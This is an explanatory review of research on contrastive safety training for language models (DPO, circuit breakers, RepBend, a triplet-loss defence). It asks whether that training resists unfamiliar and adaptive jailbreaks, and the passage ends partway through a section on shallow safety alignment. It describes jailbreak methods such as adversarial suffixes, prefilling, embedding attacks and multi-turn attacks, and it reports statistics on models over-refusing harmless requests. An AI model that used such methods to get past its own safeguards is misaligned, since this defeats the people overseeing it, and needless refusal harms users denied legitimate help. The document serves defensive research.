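# Whether contrastive safety training resists unfamiliar jailbreaks

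## What refusal training, jailbreaks and unfamiliar attacks are

Companies that offer large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making weapons or illegal drugs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Contrastive safety training is a family of countermeasures in which developers show the model safe and unsafe examples together and train it to separate the two more sharply, hoping this will make the model harder to jailbreak. Researchers disagree about whether it also stops kinds of attack that were absent from the training data, partly because they disagree about how models work internally and partly because they use the same words, especially "robust" and "unseen", for different tests.

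### From tokens to refusals

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. An answer of 300 tokens therefore takes 300 predictions, each of which depends on the prompt and the part of the answer already written.

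A language model processes text through a stack of layers. It first turns each token into a vector, called an embedding. Each layer then computes an update and adds it to the vectors it received, and the last layer's output gives the probabilities for the next token. The model's internal representation of a text at a given layer is the vector of activations there. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) bases its defence on the idea that a harmful answer can take many formats while its representation stands for the same concept in all of them. How far this is true has to be tested.

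A model trained on web text can continue almost any text, including harmful instructions, so developers train it to refuse afterwards. Supervised refusal training pairs harmful requests with refusals and makes the refusals' tokens more probable. Preference training uses two responses to each request, one preferred and one rejected. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes its two common forms. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a separate reward model on people's choices between responses, then uses its scores to train the language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no reward model and directly raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. For safety, the preferred response can be a refusal and the rejected one a harmful answer, which makes the method contrastive in a simple sense. Other contrastive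 methods work on the model's internal representations, and the best known is circuit breakers. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) moves the representations of harmful text away from their original positions, so that a harmful answer breaks down as the model writes it.

All of this training produces a refusal boundary, the line between requests a model answers and requests it declines. For example, a well-trained model will explain what methamphetamine does to the body but decline to explain how to make it, even though the two questions share a topic and much of their vocabulary. One can look for this boundary in the model's behaviour or in its internal representations.

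*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used to train its models to judge the user's intent from the request, then either comply fully or refuse. This worked on openly malicious requests but was unreliable when the wording obscured the user's purpose. For GPT-5, the company changed the reward to the product of the answer's safety and helpfulness scores, so a general but safe answer can earn more than a bare refusal. A model trained this way has to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable answers as well as requests. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the open models that Simko and colleagues call standard baselines for research on defences, predate the change.

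### The kinds of attack

In *SoK*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) catalogue 116 attacks and 63 defences. They stress that newer models refuse plain harmful requests much better than older ones, but that this improvement does not make them robust to jailbreaks. Seven families of attack matter for contrastive training.

Three of these attacks interfere with the model's input or output in ways that ordinary conversation does not. An adversarial suffix is a machine-optimised string that the attacker adds to a harmful request to make the model comply. The standard method for finding such strings, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), needs the model's weights, but *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) notes that suffixes found on one model also work on others, including proprietary ones. An embedding attack alters the input vectors directly instead of the text, so it can produce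 inputs that match no string of tokens. It also requires the model's weights, and Zou and colleagues call it unrealistically strong and use it as a stress test. In prefilling, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model continues from there.

The other four need only text. Role-play attacks give the model a persona or a fictional scene in which its rules supposedly do not apply, and ordinary users write them without technical access. Multi-turn attacks spread over several messages, each milder than the final aim. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) points out that each message then looks harmless on its own, so the attack is hard to catch with a defence that examines one turn at a time. Attacks in other languages put the request into a language that got little coverage in safety training. Many-shot attacks use a long prompt containing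 many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Their success grows with the number of examples, according to *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026).

A common explanation sorts attacks by the weakness they exploit. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes some attacks as exploiting competing objectives, because they set a model's training to refuse against its training to follow instructions or continue text plausibly. It describes others as exploiting mismatched generalisation, because they use kinds of input that pretraining covered but safety training barely touched. Prefilling is a fairly clear example of competing objectives, and a request in a rare language is a fairly clear example of mismatched generalisation. If the explanation is right, a defence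 could work well against one kind of attack and do little against the other.

### Three different tests

An in-distribution attack is of the same kind as the attacks in the defence's training data. An unseen attack is of a kind absent from that data, and the tester picks it without regard to the defence. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence. Papers report results against all three as robustness.

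A model can pass an in-distribution test by learning the marks of an attack instead of the harm in a request. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, trained a Mistral model against suffixes that GCG kept re-optimising as training went on, pushing the model away from the compliant text and toward a fixed refusal. GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time, against 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG. Zou and colleagues later tested an adversarially trained Mistral of this type beside an ordinary refusal-trained one, using both GCG and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request in readable prose:

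| Attack | Refusal-trained Mistral | Mistral trained against GCG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% |

The two models also differ in other parts of their training, so the comparison is loose. Still, a gap of 81 points on one attack and 10 on the other is what one would expect if the defence had mostly learned to resist the attack it was trained on.

Narrow training data does not always have this effect. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects and rescales a few of a model's attention heads, the components that bring in information from elsewhere in the text. The defence rejected 96.44% of attacks on average when trained only on plain harmful requests, without suffixes or jailbreak templates, and 96.58% when trained on three families of harmful examples. So transfer to unseen attacks is possible, at least for this defence and these attacks.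 "Unseen" is also a matter of degree. For a defence trained on role-play attacks, a new persona in a familiar template is much less of a change than an embedding attack, and the defence may stop the first but not the second.

A defence that passes a test on unseen attacks may still fail against an attacker who knows how it works. Research on image classifiers established this years earlier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an adversary constructs after the defence has been fully specified, using knowledge of it, within stated limits on what the adversary may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains why existing attacks are a poor substitute: they were tuned on earlier defences and may fail on a new one for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, a defence can distort the gradients that an attack program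 follows, so that the program fails even though just as many dangerous inputs exist as before. The 2019 paper therefore calls withstanding non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient".

The same gap has appeared with language models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) studied a related problem, hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The defences that seemed strongest against fixed attacks let through up to 50.0% of adaptive ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 recent defences. Reported attack success had been near zero for most of the 12, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

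A test on unseen attacks estimates how well a model resists a chosen list of attacks on average, while an adaptive test searches for the worst case. The average is useful to a developer who mainly worries about people pasting in jailbreaks they found online, but it poorly predicts how often a skilled and patient attacker will succeed.

### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. A judge, normally another model, scores the answers, and the choice of judge can greatly change the result.

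HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them purely textual, in categories such as cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. Its judge is a version of Llama 2 13B that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned to decide whether a response exhibits the behaviour. A clear attempt at the behaviour counts as a success even if the content is wrong, because they wanted to measure the tested model's safeguards separately from its competence.

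Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted to know how much an answer would help an attacker. They assembled 313 forbidden prompts with checkable answers and scored each response like this:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the judge rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, then rescales both to 0 to 1. Rambling that contains no information scores zero, just as a refusal does. Many earlier papers searched the response for stock refusal phrases and counted the jailbreak as a success if they found none. That method overstated success by 0.484 compared with human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The StrongREJECT judge was off by 0.012 and HarmBench's by 0.013. The StrongREJECT paper says much of the overstatement arose because jailbreaks that get past safety training also tend to make the model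 less capable.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an attack's measured success rate can depend on the judge. Attacks in rarely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when judged by phrase matching and 2.7% of the time when judged by the StrongREJECT criteria. In a sample of 50 responses from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 attempts. When Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 each undisguised request 100 times, half of the requests produced at least one response that the stricter judge scored as harmful.

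Estimates of the judges' accuracy vary widely. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on 400 responses. JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions, agreed with people 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and HarmBench 88.3%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), with 6,642 human labels, found that a different set of judges, including HarmBench's, performed close to chance when the attacks, target models and topics varied. The samples probably account for part of the difference, since the second study labelled only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already marked as harmful, which removes the easy cases. Its result is especially relevant to defences, because a defended model may write in a style unlike anything in the judge's training data. A fall from 80% to 5% under one judge is probably real, but a difference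 between 8% in one paper and 4% in another may not reflect any real difference between the defences.

### Refusing too much

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without a measure of over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that share words or topics with harmful ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts made by minimal edits. A question about how to kill a Python process, for example, is paired with one about killing a person. The original Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%, which the researchers attributed to oversensitivity to particular words. Current models do far better, and *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found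 the classic over-refusal test suites close to saturated.

Refusing more often does not by itself make a model safer. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation across 21 open models between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). One model, Airavata, refused 40.70% of the harmless requests but still complied with 11.70% of the harmful ones.

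### Three views of what the training does

The first view is that separation generalises. Zou and colleagues argue that the representation behind a harmful answer does not depend on the attack that elicits it, so training that moves this representation should stop attacks nobody had thought of. The second view is that safety training is shallow, changing the model's output probabilities mainly at the first few tokens and leaving the harmful content more or less intact for an attack that gets past them. The third view is that a model refuses requests that resemble the harmful ones it was trained on, so separating harmful from harmless requests more sharply in the training data does little against a request in a form that safety training never covered.

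## The case that separating harmful from harmless outputs stops unseen attacks

People can ask for a bomb recipe in endless ways, but every successful attack has to end with the model writing a bomb recipe. Zou and colleagues designed circuit breakers around this asymmetry. The method disables the process that writes harmful text, so developers need only examples of harmful outputs. With adversarial training, which repairs one vulnerability at a time, they have to anticipate the next attack.

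Zou and colleagues also argue that because models write one token at a time, an attack has to keep working through the whole answer. A filter that inspects the request has one chance to catch the attack, while a defence that acts on internal representations has a chance at every token, even after the model has started to comply.

Both arguments rest on the empirical assumption that harmful answers share something inside the model that harmless answers lack. If phishing emails and malware relied on separate mechanisms, a defence trained on one would miss the other. If malware relied on the same mechanisms as ordinary programming, the defence would damage the model's ability to program.

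### Whether harmful outputs share a mechanism

The best recent evidence for the assumption comes from a study that did not train a defence. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual weights that a model needs to write harmful answers. They collected harmful answers from a jailbroken copy of each model and estimated, for each weight, how much less probable those answers would become if that weight were zero. They then took the highest-scoring weights, excluded any that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero.

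Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 2.5 models under eight kinds of jailbreak, while preserving most general abilities. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the pruned model often produced incoherent text instead of a usable answer. Pruning based on one kind of harm also reduced others. Removing the weights identified from malware examples alone reduced hate speech and instructions for physical violence, even though the researchers had excluded malware examples that overlapped with those categories.

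This kind of pruning does not work on every ability. Orgad and colleagues tried it on factual knowledge and could not separate that from everything else. They also found that the separation between harmful and harmless outputs depends on training. In OLMo 3 7B, whose developers released checkpoints from each training stage, the apparent separation after supervised training vanished once the researchers disabled refusal. They could impair harmful answers independently of refusal only from the DPO stage onward. This is encouraging for contrastive training, since DPO is the first stage that shows the model good and bad responses side by side. But the stages also differ in their data and in how much training came before, so the contrast may not be the cause.

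The result has limits that matter for the defences below. The weights are necessary for harmful answers but are not the whole mechanism. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful behaviour, so the knowledge was still there. The pruned models also refused more harmless questions on nearby topics, such as financial advice. Treating harmful output as one thing therefore seems to be a useful approximation, though its boundary with harmless output is not sharp.

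### DPO as a contrast between two responses

Preference training is the simplest way to push safe and unsafe outputs apart. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to earn a high reward without drifting too far from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage. They showed that the best possible model for a given reward has a simple form: it takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by an exponential function of the reward. One can turn this around and read the reward off the two models' probabilities. The term that makes this hard to compute depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. What remains is the DPO loss:

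L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here x is the request, y_w is the preferred response, and y_l is the rejected one. π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference. Training averages this loss over all pairs in the dataset.

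Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred response is a refusal and the rejected one is a harmful answer. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training makes the refusal 148 times more likely and the harmful answer 148 times less likely, the logarithms become 5 and −5, and the loss falls to about 0.31. Making the refusal 22,000 times more likely without changing the harmful answer's probability would give the same loss. The loss therefore depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, not on how much of that gap comes from suppressing the harmful answer.

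Training weights each pair by how wrongly the model ranks it, so pairs where the model favours the rejected response produce larger updates than pairs it already ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

People sometimes prefer a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal, so ordinary preference data can reward the unsafe response. *BSO* (2026) describes a fix called SafeDPO, which swaps the preferred and rejected labels whenever the preferred response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe. SafeDPO also adds a safety margin to the loss.

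The DPO formula uses only output probabilities, but training on outputs can still rearrange a model's internal representations. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) measured the distance between safe and harmful prompts in the final hidden layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that all the alignment methods it tested increased it. The paper uses this distance as a measure of robustness, citing earlier work that found the two correlated. This is weak evidence that the training stops unseen attacks, because the distance was measured on ordinary safe and harmful prompts, while attacks try to make a harmful prompt look different.

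Direct tests of DPO as a safety method have had weaker results. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train two models on pairs of refusals and harmful answers. DPO reduced Llama 3 8B's compliance with plain HarmBench requests from 22.19% to 3.13%, and with WildGuardTest, which mixes plain and disguised harmful requests, from 15.49% to 0.67%. However, its compliance with harmless prompts that merely look like attacks also fell, from 92.0% to 28.4%, so the model had mostly learned to refuse anything suspicious. Mistral 7B kept answering almost all of the harmless prompts, but it still complied with 25.63% of the plain HarmBench requests and 36.45% of the WildGuardTest requests.

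The same study also tested negative preference optimisation (NPO), a relative of DPO that lowers the probability of harmful answers without needing a preferred answer to pair with each. On Llama 3 trained with NPO, five text-only attacks succeeded 1.08% of the time on average. NPO did much worse against attacks that use the model's internals or output channel, with prefilling succeeding 20.42% of the time and an embedding attack 51.67%. Yousefpour and colleagues attribute this to NPO acting only on outputs. Their own defence, which acts on representations, let through 3.00% of the text attacks and 3.33% of the others. This is a good reason to train a model's representations as well as its outputs.

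### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers compare the model with its own earlier self. Zou and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy on two sets of text. The first contains harmful material. The second contains ordinary conversations, which the model should go on handling as before. The two losses are:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, h′))

retain loss = ‖r − r′‖

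The vectors h and h′ are the original and new models' representations of a harmful text, and r and r′ are their representations of a harmless one. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It is 1 at the start, when the models are identical, and 0 when the new vector is at right angles to the old one. The maximum stops training from pushing the new vector past that point. The retain loss is the distance between the old and new representations of harmless text, so it penalises any change to them.

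Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and shifts gradually until the two losses count equally. It took 150 steps and about 20 minutes on a single GPU. The rerouting loss pushes the harmful representation away from its original direction without specifying a new one. A model that starts a harmful answer therefore tends to lapse into nonsense, which affects how one scores the attacks.

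The training data closely follow the argument about outputs. An uncensored model wrote the harmful requests and answers, and the researchers discarded any that were too similar to HarmBench's test behaviours. Llama 3 already refuses most harmful requests, so a harmful request followed by a harmful answer may not put it in the state it would be in while complying. The researchers therefore added examples that contained only the harmful answer, without the request. Adding them made the model harder to attack through requests, lowering the average success rate over six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

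These were the headline results for Llama 3 8B in 2024:

| Test | Refusal training only | With circuit breakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG suffix | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR rewording | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding attack | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Direct change to internal representations | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% |

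The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, fell only slightly, from 8.05 to 8.00. The average on Mistral 7B fell from 76.7% to 9.8%.

Prefilling is the most impressive result, because this attack should fail if the argument about repeated chances is right. The researchers examined the model's representations as it processed a prefilled opening about making an illegal drug, and found that they had shifted away from their old positions before the model wrote a word of its own. When the researchers disguised the drug's name with unusual spelling and repeated the test on Mistral, the defence still worked, but the shift came later, after the model had begun to write.

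PAIR remained the most successful text attack, at 7.5% on Llama and 23.3% on Mistral, possibly because rewording a request in fluent prose also changes the model's reply. A suffix or a prefilled opening leaves the target answer mostly unchanged. If the answer becomes, for example, a story or a general overview, the assumption of a single harmful output is weaker.

None of these attacks was in the training data, but they were not entirely new to the developers. Zou and colleagues chose hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) by testing on static attacks (prompts prepared in advance) from HarmBench's validation set. This leaks far less information than training on the attacks would, but it favours settings that suit HarmBench's attacks. It also doesn't test resistance to adaptive attacks, which later proved much more effective against circuit breakers.

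A simpler method in the same paper independently supports the idea. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful from harmless responses by the model's activations, using the same data as for the circuit breakers. The software stopped the answer whenever the probe flagged a token. On five tests with Llama 3, the better probe reduced average attack success from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. A classifier trained on harmful answers but no attacks could therefore catch most attacks, which is consistent with harmful answers producing similar activations whatever prompted them. However, the attackers did not know about the probe, and Zou and colleagues caution that probes are generally easy to defeat when attackers know about them.

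To test whether protection carries over to new kinds of harm, Zou and colleagues split their training data into six categories, trained a model on each and tested it on the others. For Llama 3, protection depended largely on how close the test category was to the training category, and broad categories such as illegal activities transferred better than narrow ones such as cybercrime. Mistral was less sensitive to the training category. Orgad and colleagues found stronger transfer between harms, but they removed weights instead of retraining the model. Taking the two results together, I think developers who use circuit breakers can skip cataloguing attacks but still need a fairly complete, though shorter, list of harms.

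### RepBend and the triplet loss

Circuit breakers move harmful representations away from where they were and do not say where they should go. Two later defences fill that gap.

Yousefpour and colleagues call theirs RepBend. It minimises four terms together:

L = ½‖v_s‖ − α‖v_u‖ − β · cos(A_u) + γ · KL

The vector v_s is the change in a safe text's representation from the original model to the new one, and v_u is the same change for an unsafe text. The first term keeps v_s small, and the second rewards a large v_u. The third term, which is new compared with circuit breakers, rewards a high average cosine similarity between all the unsafe representations in a batch, so that unsafe requests lead to one uniform, refusal-like state. The last term uses a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions to keep the new model's next-token predictions on safe text close to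 the original's.

Across eight attacks, RepBend reduced the average success rate from 34.00% to 3.13% on Llama 3 8B and from 60.64% to about 3.2% on Mistral. Yousefpour and colleagues classify seven of the eight as out of distribution, which is too generous. One consists of plain HarmBench requests with no attack. Others use jailbreak prompts collected from the internet, and RepBend's training data already included adversarially written prompts. GCG, prefilling and the embedding attack are the real tests of transfer, and their success rates against RepBend on Llama were between 2.50% and 4.17%. RepBend did worse on the benchmark that matched its training data, at 7.34%, probably because the benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the label "out of distribution" is a poor guide to how hard a test is.

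RepBend's second term has a practical weakness because its loss can keep falling without limit as the unsafe representations move outward, so the developer has to stop training at the right moment. Simko and colleagues tested the public RepBend version of Llama 3 and found that its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had dropped from 75.36% to 49.05%. Some answers began with a correct calculation and then broke down into fragments of words.

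Their own defence uses the triplet loss, which researchers first developed for face recognition. The loss takes an anchor a, a positive p that should be close to the anchor, and a negative n that should be far from it.

L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

The function d is a distance and m is a margin, set here to 0.5. If the anchor is 0.6 from the positive and 0.4 from the negative, the loss is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7, and training will pull the positive nearer or push the negative away. If the distances are 0.1 and 1.0, the sum is −0.4, so the loss is zero and the triplet has no effect on training. This removes RepBend's runaway problem, because the loss doesn't reward further separation once the negative is farther than the positive by at least the margin.

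Simko and colleagues use two such losses. In one, the anchor is the new representation of a harmful text. Its negative is the same text's old representation, and its positive is the average of the new harmful representations in the batch, so harmful texts leave their old positions and gather in a cluster. In the other, the anchor is the new representation of a harmless text. Its positive is that text's old representation, and its negative is the harmful cluster. A further term, as in RepBend, keeps the predictions on harmless text close to the original's. The three defences compare as follows:

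| What the loss asks for | Circuit breakers | RepBend | Triplet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless text keeps its old representation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful text leaves its old representation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful texts gather together | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless texts stay away from harmful ones | No | No | Yes |

Simko and colleagues prove that the older losses are special cases of theirs. Setting two of the four distances to zero and choosing a suitable margin gives the circuit breaker loss. Setting one distance to zero and making the margin arbitrarily large gives the RepBend loss without its last term.

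All of these guarantees cover only the sampled training pairs, which Simko and colleagues drew from 10,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful examples. A loss of zero means that the texts in a batch satisfied the margin in the layers the developers chose. It does not constrain how the model represents any other text, so an attack that leads the model to a harmful answer through an internal state unlike any in the sample may still work. Only experiments can show whether the separation generalises to such states.

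One way to shrink the gap is to seek out examples that a model easily confuses with the opposite class, known in contrastive learning as hard negatives. Plain harmful requests make poor hard negatives because a refusal-trained model refuses them. Simko and colleagues therefore insert a small trainable module between two layers of the model and train it to alter the activations until the model produces harmful answers. They take 30% of the harmful representations from the model in this attacked state and the other 70% from ordinary harmful text. They move the module to a new random layer every 30 steps so that the defence does not adapt to attacks at a single layer.

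This is a sensible improvement, but it gives up some of the original idea, because Zou and colleagues promised a defence that didn't need adversarial training and hard negatives bring back a form of it. Hard negatives also make the embedding attack less of an unseen attack for this version of the defence, since both the module and the attack change vectors inside the model.

### Results for the triplet defence, and two judges that disagree

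Simko and colleagues tested the defences on Llama 3 8B with two strong attacks, REINFORCE-GCG and an embedding attack. They ran REINFORCE-GCG, a version of the suffix attack that uses reinforcement learning, on 80 harmful behaviours. They ran the embedding attack on 41 behaviours with six settings and kept the most harmful result for each behaviour. They scored every answer with the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges, and counted a StrongREJECT score above 0.5 as a successful attack.

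| Defence | REINFORCE-GCG (HarmBench) | REINFORCE-GCG (StrongREJECT) | Embedding (HarmBench) | Embedding (StrongREJECT) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.50% | 40.00% | 100.00% | 90.24% |
| Circuit breakers | 13.75% | 3.75% | 90.24% | 29.27% |
| RepBend | 11.25% | 6.25% | 73.17% | 39.02% |
| Triplet | 0.00% | 0.00% | 65.85% | 12.20% |
| Triplet with hard negatives | 3.75% | 2.50% | 75.61% | 4.88% |

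The suffix result is clearly good. REINFORCE-GCG beat circuit breakers on 11 of the 80 behaviours and the plain triplet defence on none. But each behaviour got only one attempt, and zero out of 80 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. The paper's summary reports the 0% alongside a fall to 5% against embedding attacks, but the two figures come from different models. The 5% came from the version with hard negatives, which failed to stop three of the suffix attacks.

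The embedding columns are harder to interpret because the two judges disagree. Against the plain triplet defence, the attack succeeded on 27 of 41 behaviours according to the HarmBench judge and on 5 according to StrongREJECT. Simko and colleagues think the HarmBench judge tends to decide from the first words of an answer, even when the rest is nonsense. That fits the attack's design, since it adjusts the input vectors only until the model begins its answer with agreement. A model with one of these defences may write a compliant first sentence and then become incoherent. Such an answer can pass on HarmBench, which requires only a clear attempt, but it gets no credit from StrongREJECT.

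Souly and colleagues found that the two judges were about equally close to human ratings on ordinary answers. But those answers came from standard chat models and one model without safety training. None had a defence designed to scramble its output, so the agreement may not extend to answers that start well and then become incoherent. Mu found a milder form of this problem in a set of 330 answers that contained no refusals. People had labelled only 73 of them as successful jailbreaks, and the automatic judges' positive verdicts were considerably less reliable than on a set that included refusals. Defences of this family produce many such ambiguous answers.

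StrongREJECT is the better measure of whether an attacker obtains anything useful, and the fairer test of a defence meant to make harmful answers useless. The HarmBench figure still suggests that the attack got the model past its refusal boundary on about two thirds of the behaviours, and that the breakdown afterwards kept the answers from being useful. The 0.5 threshold also hides partial successes, since an answer with half of the required information can fall just below it.

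The strength of the attack affected the results at least as much as the choice of judge. Zou and colleagues had reported a 9.6% success rate for an embedding attack on Llama 3 with circuit breakers. Simko and colleagues attacked the public version of that model, also using the HarmBench judge, and got 90.24%. They used a better optimiser, started from meaningful text instead of a row of identical letters, and took the best of six settings. Individually, the settings still averaged 38.67%. The ranking of defences also changed with the settings, so testing with only one could be misleading about which defence was better. By StrongREJECT, one setting succeeded 20% of the time against RepBend and 2% against circuit breakers, while another succeeded 2% of the time against RepBend and 12% against circuit breakers.

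### Weaker results on Mistral

Simko and colleagues also trained the triplet defence on Mistral 7B, with the settings they had used for Llama. The embedding attack then gave these results:

| Defence | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100.00% | 92.68% |
| Circuit breakers | 85.37% | 41.46% |
| Triplet | 97.56% | 34.15% |

The triplet defence does slightly better than circuit breakers when measured by StrongREJECT, with 14 successful attacks out of 41 compared with 17, but worse when measured by HarmBench, with 40 compared with 35. Either way, an attacker with access to the weights gets a useful answer about a third of the time.

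Simko and colleagues suggest that settings tuned for Mistral might have done better. Mistral's earlier training may also matter. Orgad and colleagues found that an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, which had no explicit alignment training, showed no separation between harmful generation and other abilities once they disabled refusal. If contrastive defences mainly sharpen a distinction that a model has already learned in safety training, they should work better on Llama 3, which had much more of that training. This is a guess, and it fits poorly with Yousefpour and colleagues' report that an embedding attack succeeded only 2.50% of the time against RepBend on Mistral. But the circuit-breaker figure rose so far under a stronger attack that I would not put much weight on the RepBend result until someone repeats the test with several settings.

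### Which part of the loss does the work

Simko and colleagues tested which terms of their defence matter by training reduced versions on Llama 3 and repeating the embedding attack. The version closest to circuit breakers, with neither clustering nor explicit separation, failed on 9 of 41 behaviours (21.95%), as scored by StrongREJECT. Adding the term that clusters harmful representations cut this to 3 (7.32%). Then adding the term that separates harmless from harmful representations raised it to 5 (12.20%), and finally adding hard negatives lowered it to 2 (4.88%).

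The samples are small, and a difference of two behaviours could easily be chance. Still, the largest improvement came from moving harmful text towards the same place. The most contrastive term, which pushes harmless and harmful text apart, made no clear difference against this attack. It helped slightly against ordinary GCG suffixes, whose success rate fell from 1.43% to zero. It also raised a measure of how consistently the defence moves harmful text after translation or random capitalisation, from 0.78 to 0.80. A score of 1 means that altered text moves as far as the original.

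The margin seems to matter more. The reduced version closest to RepBend caps the distances, and it failed on 7.32% of behaviours, compared with 39.02% for the public RepBend model. It also lost about 1.5 points on the school mathematics problems, while RepBend lost 26. The two models came from different training runs, so the cap may not explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison suggests that moving harmful representations a moderate, bounded distance toward a shared state protects the model better and damages it less than moving them as far as possible.

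## The case that safety training reaches only the first few output tokens

Circuit breakers and the triplet defence act on harmful text wherever it appears in an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary safety training, by contrast, changes a model's output probabilities mainly at the first few tokens, where the model learns to open with a refusal. Further into an answer, the trained model predicts nearly the same text as the base model, which has had pretraining but no safety training. They call this shallow safety alignment.

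An extreme case shows how such a model could pass an ordinary test. The probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer | first token)

If training lowers the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1, the product is 0 and the model never gives the harmful answer. But if something else supplies the first token, the model completes the answer every time.

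### Evidence from Llama 2 and Gemma

Refusals in the models that Qi and colleagues studied are formulaic. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". To find out how much those few words matter, the researchers took the base versions of both models and started each answer with a refusal phrase. These are the shares of harmful answers:

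| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When given the longest refusal opening, the base models were about as safe as the chat versions, which gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time without a supplied opening. Pretraining text contains plenty of refusals, so a base model can already continue one. Safety training could therefore make a model refuse by teaching it only the opening words.

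That the shortcut exists does not prove that training takes it. Qi and colleagues looked for signs of it with the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the trained model gives each possible next token v the probability p(v) and the base model gives it q(v), then:

KL = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

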